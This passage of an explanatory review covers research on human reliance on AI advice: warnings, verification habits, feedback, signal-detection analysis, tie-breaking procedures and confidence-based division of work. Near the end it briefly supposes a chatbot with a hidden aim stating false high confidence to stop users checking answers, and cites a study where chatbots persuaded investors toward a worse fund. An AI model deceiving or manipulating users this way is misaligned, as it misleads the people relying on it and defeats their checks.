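Warnings worked better in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). In its experiments, participants played clinicians who diagnosed a made-up disease by judging whether tissue samples had more dark or light cells. An AI gave them advice that was wrong in a consistent way. They followed fewer of its wrong suggestions when told it was wrong 20% of the time than when told it was right 80% of the time, which means the same thing. A general warning about errors and bias also made them less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes when they later worked without it.

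People could do this task well on their own, and the AI's mistakes were easy to see, so they were right to rely on it less. Peters and Scharlau's participants, by contrast, mostly needed to rely on their AI more. Even with a warning, though, people who had the AI made more errors in the third experiment than people who had no AI. This partly supports Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training and instructions can't prevent people from acting on a machine's mistakes.

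Peters and Scharlau compare their instruction to the disclaimers that chatbots display. They note that another team did reduce over-reliance with a disclaimer that stayed on screen throughout, so a single caution at the start may be too easy to forget. But users who accept every answer and users who already reject too many good ones would still see the same permanent disclaimer.

### Can checking teach people to trust too much?

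Rowe argues in *"Always verify AI" trains students to trust it more, not less* (2026) that telling people to verify everything an AI produces, as universities and employers often do, can backfire. As AI improves, its remaining errors are those students are least able to catch. Each time a student checks and finds nothing wrong, she trusts the AI a little more, even if she missed a mistake. She also gets no reward for checking, so she gradually stops.

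Suppose 10% of an AI's answers are wrong and a user's checks catch one mistake in five. After checking 100 answers, she will have found about two mistakes. If she assumes that her checks catch everything, she will estimate the error rate at 2% and believe the other 98 answers are all correct, although about eight of them are wrong.

Her mistake in this example is overestimating her own checks. If she knew that they caught only a fifth of errors, she could multiply the error rate she finds by five to get the right one. If her checks were good, finding few mistakes would be a sound reason to trust the AI more and check it less. Rowe treats rising trust as a failure of the lesson, but it may be correct when the AI is reliable.

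The claim that people check less when their checks find nothing is plausible. Most of the volunteer's checks find no error even when she follows the best rule, so a person who judged checks by how often they found something would stop too early. Something similar seems to happen with physical danger. Aerossurance describes a near miss close to Doncaster in 2015, in which railway workers walked back from a job while trains were still running. They had done the same earlier that day without trouble and assumed it would be fine again.

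Rowe presents no data, however, and the evidence from automation is mixed. Matzen and colleagues' participants noticed fewer mistakes when mistakes were rare, but Bagheri and Jamieson found that people with very reliable automation got better at monitoring it. To test the argument directly, researchers would have to follow students for months and record how often they check, what they find and how accurate they think the AI is. Rowe recommends teaching students to tell which claims they can check independently and which they can only accept because they trust the source, and this recommendation doesn't depend on how such a test turns out.

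### Learning from feedback

Nobody tells the student which mistakes she missed. Most participants in experiments on AI advice don't get this feedback either, so the experiments may make people look worse at using AI than they are.

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the person was more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a clear difference.

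*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 studies in that analysis for what participants had a chance to learn. The typical experiment had a single session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback. Only ten studies told any participants the right answer after each decision. The table compares results with and without this feedback, in standard deviations, with the range of plausible values in brackets. A positive number means the person and the AI together beat the better of the two alone.

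| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Studies in which the AI explained its answers | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

The clearest result is that explanations without feedback were associated with worse performance. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. Without feedback, people can't tell whether convincing explanations are more likely to come with right answers.

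The evidence for feedback itself is weaker. Both positive estimates are uncertain enough that the true effects could be zero or negative, and the one for explanations with feedback is based on only 24 comparisons. None of the studies tested feedback by giving it to only some participants, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues adjusted for a dozen such differences, one at a time, and the direction of the results stayed the same.

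Other experiments suggest that feedback helps only when people have something useful to learn. Li and Steyvers's participants learned from feedback which confidence scores to trust, but Bartlett and McCarley's participants did worse than their aid even with feedback. Berger and colleagues followed learning over time in three studies and found that people came to side with a more accurate AI only when they had informative signals.

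Outside the laboratory, feedback is usually incomplete, as it is for the tenant if she wrongly stays. An employer can provide some of the missing feedback by slipping known mistakes into the work and telling staff whether they caught them. A similar method helps people miss fewer targets in visual search, though it seems to help mainly with the kinds of target they have practised on.

### Predictions that still need a test

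People mostly adjust their checking in the direction the models predict when errors become rarer, stakes rise or checks become easier. It is less clear that they check more after an AI gets worse. Tan and colleagues showed that people can often detect a decline, but pressing a "failure" button doesn't show that they would check the next answer more carefully.

We know almost nothing about whether people change their checking by the right amount, because that depends on how long they spend on it. For example, under the square-root rule, when the error rate is 10%, the bookkeeper should check for 6.9 minutes if a mistake costs him $400 and 15.9 minutes if it costs $1,600. Researchers could test this by varying the payment for a correct summary and timing the checks. If they also varied the quality of the tools, they could see whether checking time rises and then falls as checks become more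 effective.

Testing the predictions about limited time requires a different design. Participants would have one hour for twenty answers, and the researchers would raise every error rate together. A rational participant would keep the same checking plan. To test whether lasting danger can justify less caution, the researchers would also have to make each check use up savings that participants could rebuild only by accepting more AI answers.

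The inspection game is untested in this setting too. A proper test would need a second group of participants to play the agency. They would earn money by misleading the first group and could see how often those participants checked.

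## Is the problem how much people trust, or what they can tell apart?

Warnings, disclaimers and published accuracy figures are meant to make people trust an AI more or less. But someone who can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones can only accept more of both or reject more of both. Some researchers therefore want to change who decides, in what order, and what each person sees first.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* defines reliance as appropriate only when people can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Guo and colleagues separate reliance loss from discrimination loss, so we can ask how much each one matters.

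### What people do when an AI disagrees with them

*Beyond AI advice*, by Julian Berger, Pantelis Analytis and two colleagues, re-analyses ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. Dermatologists looked for skin cancer and endoscopists classified growths in the bowel. Other participants judged deepfake videos, news headlines, book and beer reviews, possibly fake hotel reviews, and whether defendants would be arrested again. The AI was right 77% of the time on average, from 52% on the headlines to 87% on the hotel reviews.

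The person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. People adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own right answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong. Six of the datasets recorded each person's answer before and after the advice. For the other four, the researchers inferred the rates by comparing people who had the AI with people who didn't, so the pooled figures are approximate.

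*Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* reports an experiment with similar results. Participants made a visual judgement and then received advice from another person or an algorithm. They changed their answer in 29.5% of disagreements, close to the 29% implied by the pooled rates from the ten datasets. They changed it more often when they had been wrong, so they had some ability to tell when the advice was better.

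### How much better they could have done

People followed 34% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice that conflicted with their own answer. We used only these pooled rates to calculate d′, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong. Converting each rate into standard deviations and subtracting gives a d′ of −0.41 − (−0.84), or about 0.43, which is poor.

People who follow 34% of the AI's right answers and reject 80% of its wrong ones would be right in 52% of disagreements, little better than tossing a coin. The AI was right in 21 of every 34 disagreements, so people who followed it every time would be right in 62%.

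Someone with a d′ of 0.43 would do best to follow the AI nearly always, according to the threshold formula from signal detection theory. They would accept about 91% of its right advice and 82% of its wrong advice, and would be right in 63% of disagreements. The next table compares this improvement with the gain from getting better at telling right advice from wrong. The middle column keeps people's present leaning towards rejecting advice, and the last column replaces it with the best leaning.

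| d′ | Right in disagreements, with their present leaning | Right in disagreements, with the best leaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 52% | 63% |
| 1 | 61% | 71% |
| 2 | 76% | 85% |

So the level of trust did matter here. Correcting it would help slightly more than raising d′ from 0.43 to 1. But even with the level of trust corrected, people would still get 37% of disagreements wrong, and no further change in how much they trusted the AI would help.

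The averages also combine tasks with very different results. On the hotel reviews, which come from Lai and Tan's experiment, people alone were right 51% of the time and mainly needed to follow the AI more, as Guo and colleagues had found. On the book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. People had almost no overall tendency to follow the AI too much or too little on that task, so only getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones could have helped them much.

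### The same skill can look stubborn or gullible

The best policy in this calculation is to follow 91% of right advice and 82% of wrong advice. Those rates nearly match the 93% and 80% that Shaw and Nave describe as cognitive surrender. Whether such behaviour is sensible depends on how often the AI is right when the person and the AI disagree. The next table keeps d′ at 0.43 and changes only that frequency.

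| Disagreements in which the AI is right | Best share of right and wrong advice to follow | Result of the best policy | Result of following 34% and 20% | Result of following 91% and 82% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 91% and 82% | 63% | 52% | 63% |
| 50% | 58% and 42% | 58% | 57% | 55% |
| 38% | 18% and 9% | 63% | 62% | 46% |

Someone who follows 34% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice looks stubborn in the first row and close to ideal in the last. Someone who follows 91% of right advice and 82% of wrong advice looks ideal in the first row and gullible in the last. Because d′, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, is the same throughout, reports of over-reliance and under-reliance may describe the same weakness.

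The comparison shows that this is possible but doesn't prove it, because the tasks differ too much. Shaw and Nave's rates include questions that people would have answered the same way without the AI, so the rates for real disagreements were probably lower. Many of their participants may also have asked the AI before settling on an answer, whereas the dermatologists were experts who had already made a diagnosis.

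### Attitudes to AI

If trust were harmless in itself, people who think well of AI would accept more of its advice but do the task as well as anyone else. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 295 people, who decided whether each of 80 faces was real or computer-generated. Each face came with guidance that was right half the time. Some participants believed the guidance came from an AI, and others believed it came from people.

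The source of the guidance made no difference to accuracy or to how often participants agreed with it. But among those who thought it came from an AI, people with less negative attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from generated ones. Each point less negative on a five-point scale went with a d′ about 0.19 lower, where d′ measures how well people judged the faces, not the advice, and averaged 0.87. A separate scale of positive attitudes showed no such link, so the evidence that liking AI harms judgement is weak.

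Participants in a study by Pearson and colleagues seem to have moved towards the guidance they were given whether or not it was right. They agreed with 76% of the right guidance and 43% of the wrong, from which Pearson and colleagues conclude that they used it strategically. But someone who ignored the guidance and judged 67% of faces correctly, which was the study's baseline, would still agree with 67% of the right guidance and 33% of the wrong. Participants agreed about nine or ten percentage points more often than that in both cases.

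The participants' own reports are consistent with this. When the guidance was right, those who said they always used it agreed with it 29.6 times out of 40, the same as those who said they didn't use it. When it was wrong, those who always used it agreed with it 20.1 times out of 40, compared with 14.0 for those who didn't. But participants chose how much to use the guidance, so this difference may only mean that weaker judges relied on it more.

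### Letting a second person break the tie

*Beyond AI advice* proposes a procedure, called a hybrid confirmation tree, in which nobody has to judge the AI's advice. A person and an AI each answer the question separately. If they agree, their answer is used. If they disagree, a second person answers without seeing either answer, and the majority answer is used.

They tested it by combining answers already in the ten datasets, using every possible pair of people who had worked without AI. In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of about 4.5 points. The study did not test the procedure in a real office, and people who know they are breaking a tie might behave differently.

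It also beat AI advice that came with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons, and did about equally well in two. It did worse in three, all with the hotel reviews. On those reviews, a second person breaking the tie did little better than chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time.

If everyone's mistakes are unrelated, the procedure's accuracy is:

pa + p(1 − a)p + (1 − p)ap

Here p is how often each person is right and a is how often the AI is right. The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover disagreements that the second person settles correctly. For the hotel reviews, the formula gives about 69%, well below the AI's accuracy alone.

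The next table applies it to two people who each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions about leases correctly.

| Chatbot's accuracy | Always follow the chatbot | Always keep to one's own answer | Second person breaks ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 75% | 75% | 70% | 80.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 70% | 87% |

The procedure beats the chatbot alone when the chatbot is right less than about 84% of the time. Above that, the chatbot's answer is better evidence than two people agreeing against it, but the procedure still does only a few points worse than the chatbot alone. People can also use it without knowing in advance whether the chatbot is better than they are. Someone who picked a fixed level of trust and guessed wrong about the chatbot could lose 20 points.

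It is less clear that the procedure solves the problem of telling right advice from wrong. In the ten datasets, second people sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where it was right and 53% where it was wrong. Treating these as follow rates gives a d′ of about 0.48, hardly better than the 0.43 of people who received advice. The main difference is that second people sided with the AI much more often, perhaps because they had no earlier answer to defend. They reached the right answer in about 62% of disagreements, the same as if they had always followed the AI.

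On average, the procedure was about as accurate as the AI alone, and most of its advantage over AI advice came from correcting people's leaning towards rejection. At least one person must still approve every decision, which the law may require. The procedure also protects people from persuasion. If the letting agency's chatbot were one of the three voters, it could still give a misleading answer, but it couldn't persuade either person to agree with it.

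### What the second person costs

Ties occurred in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. On average across the ten datasets, 100 cases needed about 34 extra judgements and had four or five fewer mistakes than with AI advice. That is about one fewer mistake for every eight extra judgements. If the volunteer at the tenants' charity had a colleague who took 10 minutes over each tie, avoiding one mistake would take about 80 minutes. That is worthwhile if a mistake takes 210 minutes to fix, but not if it takes 30.

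How well the procedure works also depends on who breaks the tie. When the second person came from the least accurate third of participants, the procedure did slightly worse than AI advice. When they came from the most accurate third, it did 6 to 17 points better, with the largest gain for the weakest first judges. A hospital could therefore let junior doctors make the first diagnosis and call on a senior doctor only for disagreements. A tenant on her own has no second person to ask, except perhaps the advice line.

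Organisations that already use several people may save money with this procedure. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a three-person vote in six datasets. The procedure needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements and was up to 10 percentage points more accurate. According to the formula, it beats the vote whenever the AI is more accurate than the average person.

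### When people and AI make the same mistakes

The formula assumes that mistakes are unrelated, but a badly drafted clause may mislead everyone who reads it. Suppose two people are each right 70% of the time, a chatbot is right 75% of the time, and all three get the same one in five questions wrong. On the other questions, their mistakes are unrelated. The procedure's accuracy then falls from 80.5% to about 78%. When the first person and the chatbot agree, they are right 76% of the time instead of 87.5%.

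Berger and colleagues varied how closely people's and AI's answers matched. When people gave nearly the same answers as the AI and agreed closely with one another, the procedure could never beat both the AI alone and a vote among three people. It did best when people's mistakes were more like one another's than like the AI's.

An experiment on matching faces shows how people can miss an AI's mistakes when they make the same ones. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, by Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. When they first worked alone, participants were wrong on 11% of the pairs that the AI got right and 26% of the pairs that it got wrong. On those 26%, the person and the AI gave the same wrong answer, so there was no disagreement to prompt the person to check again.

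### Asking for advice later, or only when needed

Kokje and colleagues tested making people look at the faces before they see the AI's answer, a simpler remedy than a second person. In their first experiment, 80 people either saw the answer immediately or had to press a key to see it. When a key press was required, people asked for the answer on about 27% of the pairs.

When people asked for advice, they followed it more readily than when it appeared automatically, probably because they asked when they were unsure. When they didn't ask, they avoided some of the AI's mistakes but also missed answers that would have corrected their own. These effects cancelled out, so overall accuracy hardly changed. In a second experiment, people could request the AI's similarity score for the two faces. Those who requested it did worse than those who didn't, and they seem to have requested it because they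 already doubted the AI's verdict.

In a third experiment, 86 people answered first and saw the AI's verdict only if it disagreed. Their final accuracy was 93.2%, just above the AI's 92.5%, but not significantly better than when they saw the verdict from the start. They changed 59% of their wrong answers when the AI was right, and only 16% of their right answers when it was wrong. These rates imply a d′ of about 1.2, much higher than the pooled 0.43, and explain how people could slightly outperform the AI.

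People still held on to their first answers too much. By the threshold formula, participants with a d′ of 1.2 would have done best by following about 86% of the right advice and 44% of the wrong advice, which would have settled about 75% of disagreements correctly instead of 68%. They were also less confident when they correctly changed their minds than when they correctly kept their first answers.

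Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance. The third experiment only partly fits this conclusion. Participants who answered first rejected correct advice less often than those who saw the verdict immediately, and they accepted fewer of the wrong verdicts they saw. But when cases where they and the AI made the same mistake are included, their final answers matched a wrong AI verdict slightly more often (2.8% of all cases, compared with 2.1%).

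### Letting the AI decide when it is confident

Another procedure uses the AI's confidence to divide the work. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested it on fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026). In the first stage, 1,501 people judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each right answer and a chance of winning $20. They also saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates to match how often such statements were actually true.

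Participants were right 73.5% of the time and GPT-4o alone 73.3%, but they were good at different cases. When GPT-4o gave a probability of 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, well above chance. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it.

People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was completely unsure. Under the bookkeeper's rule, people should spend less time on answers that are less likely to be wrong, so this isn't necessarily complacency. The researchers estimate that the drop in effort made people's own evidence only slightly worse.

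From these results, Agarwal and colleagues predicted how well different procedures would work, and then tested them on new participants.

| Who decides | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People, who know only what share of all statements are true | 68.9% |
| People, who see the AI's probability for each statement | 72.3% |
| People, who see only one of three probability levels | 72.5% |
| The AI, for every statement | 73.3% |
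| The AI when confident, and people without AI advice for the rest | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, and people with AI advice for the rest | 74.9% |

The last two results are too close to distinguish. Once the AI had handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its probabilities on the rest added almost nothing. The best statistical combination of people's answers and the AI's would have reached 75.3%, so teaching people to use the advice better could have added little.

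People gave too little weight to the AI compared with their own evidence, mainly because they were overconfident in their own evidence rather than because they distrusted the AI. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's neglect of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. Of the statements that participants in the first stage called definitely false, 29% were true. Telling these people to trust AI more would not have corrected their overconfidence. By contrast, professional radiologists in an earlier study judged their own evidence well but gave the AI too little weight.

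The best division of work between people and AI changes as AI improves. With GPT-4o, the best procedure left 45.5% of statements to people. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, it would leave them 13.9%, and that their help on those would raise accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. Sol with web search was right 86.4% of the time by itself. If people made every decision after seeing Sol's probabilities, they would be right a predicted 83.0% of the time. These estimates assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's in 2024. The figures probably also understate Sol's accuracy, because in 12 of the 20 apparent mistakes the researchers examined, the official answer was wrong or ambiguous.

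This procedure requires calibrated confidence figures, which the researchers could produce because they had thousands of statements with known answers. It also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but a tenant who could lose £4,000 should not let a chatbot decide for her at 70% confidence. The procedure doesn't protect against manipulation either, because a chatbot with a hidden aim could express high confidence to keep people from checking particular answers.

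### Showing people less, or more

If people make poor use of detailed advice, simpler advice may help. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 150 loan specialists to approve the loans they expected borrowers to repay. Some specialists saw an AI's estimate of the probability of repayment, while others saw only whether that estimate was above a cut-off.

For example, a cautious specialist might refuse any loan with less than a 60% chance of repayment, even though she is paid for each right decision and so should approve anything above 50%. She will wrongly refuse an application marked 55%. If it is marked only "above 50%", she can't tell it apart from stronger ones and will probably approve it.

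Specialists who saw only whether the AI's probability was above 50% were right 4 percentage points more often than those who saw the exact figure, and 6 points more often than those who had no AI. They were also about 7% faster. But the specialists in this experiment had no useful information that the AI lacked, so anything that made them follow it more would have helped. In the fact-checking experiment, where people could find their own evidence, showing three levels worked no better than showing exact probabilities. A coarser signal makes people choose the answer the AI favours more often, but it can't help them notice when that answer is wrong.

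Showing people more of an AI's workings could in principle help them tell right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people assess used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from each source separately. When the two conclusions matched, people became more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. When the conclusions differed, people's decisions didn't change.

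Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time in both situations, which meant participants couldn't use agreement to spot its mistakes. Outside the experiment, two sources that agree are often better evidence than two that don't, so it's reasonable to treat agreement as a good sign. But the result shows that people keep doing this even when agreement no longer makes the AI more likely to be right.

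### When there is no tie to break

Nearly all of these experiments used questions with two possible answers, but chatbot users often ask more open questions. If the tenant asks, "How can I get out of my lease?", the chatbot may suggest three routes she has never heard of and leave out a fourth. She had no answer of her own that the reply could contradict, and a single confidence figure could not cover the whole reply.

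She could turn part of the reply into a question for someone else to answer separately, such as "Can I leave after six months?" That would test the claims the chatbot made. But to find the route the chatbot left out, the other person would have to read the lease and answer her original question without seeing the reply, which is most of the work she wanted the chatbot to save her.

Conversation can also change a person's view before anyone records it. In an online experiment reported in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund reduced that share by almost 30. Its influence was just as strong when people knew it came from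 a bank with an interest in their choice.

There were only two options here, so a second person could have broken a tie. But there would have been a tie only if the investors had written down their choice before talking to the chatbot.
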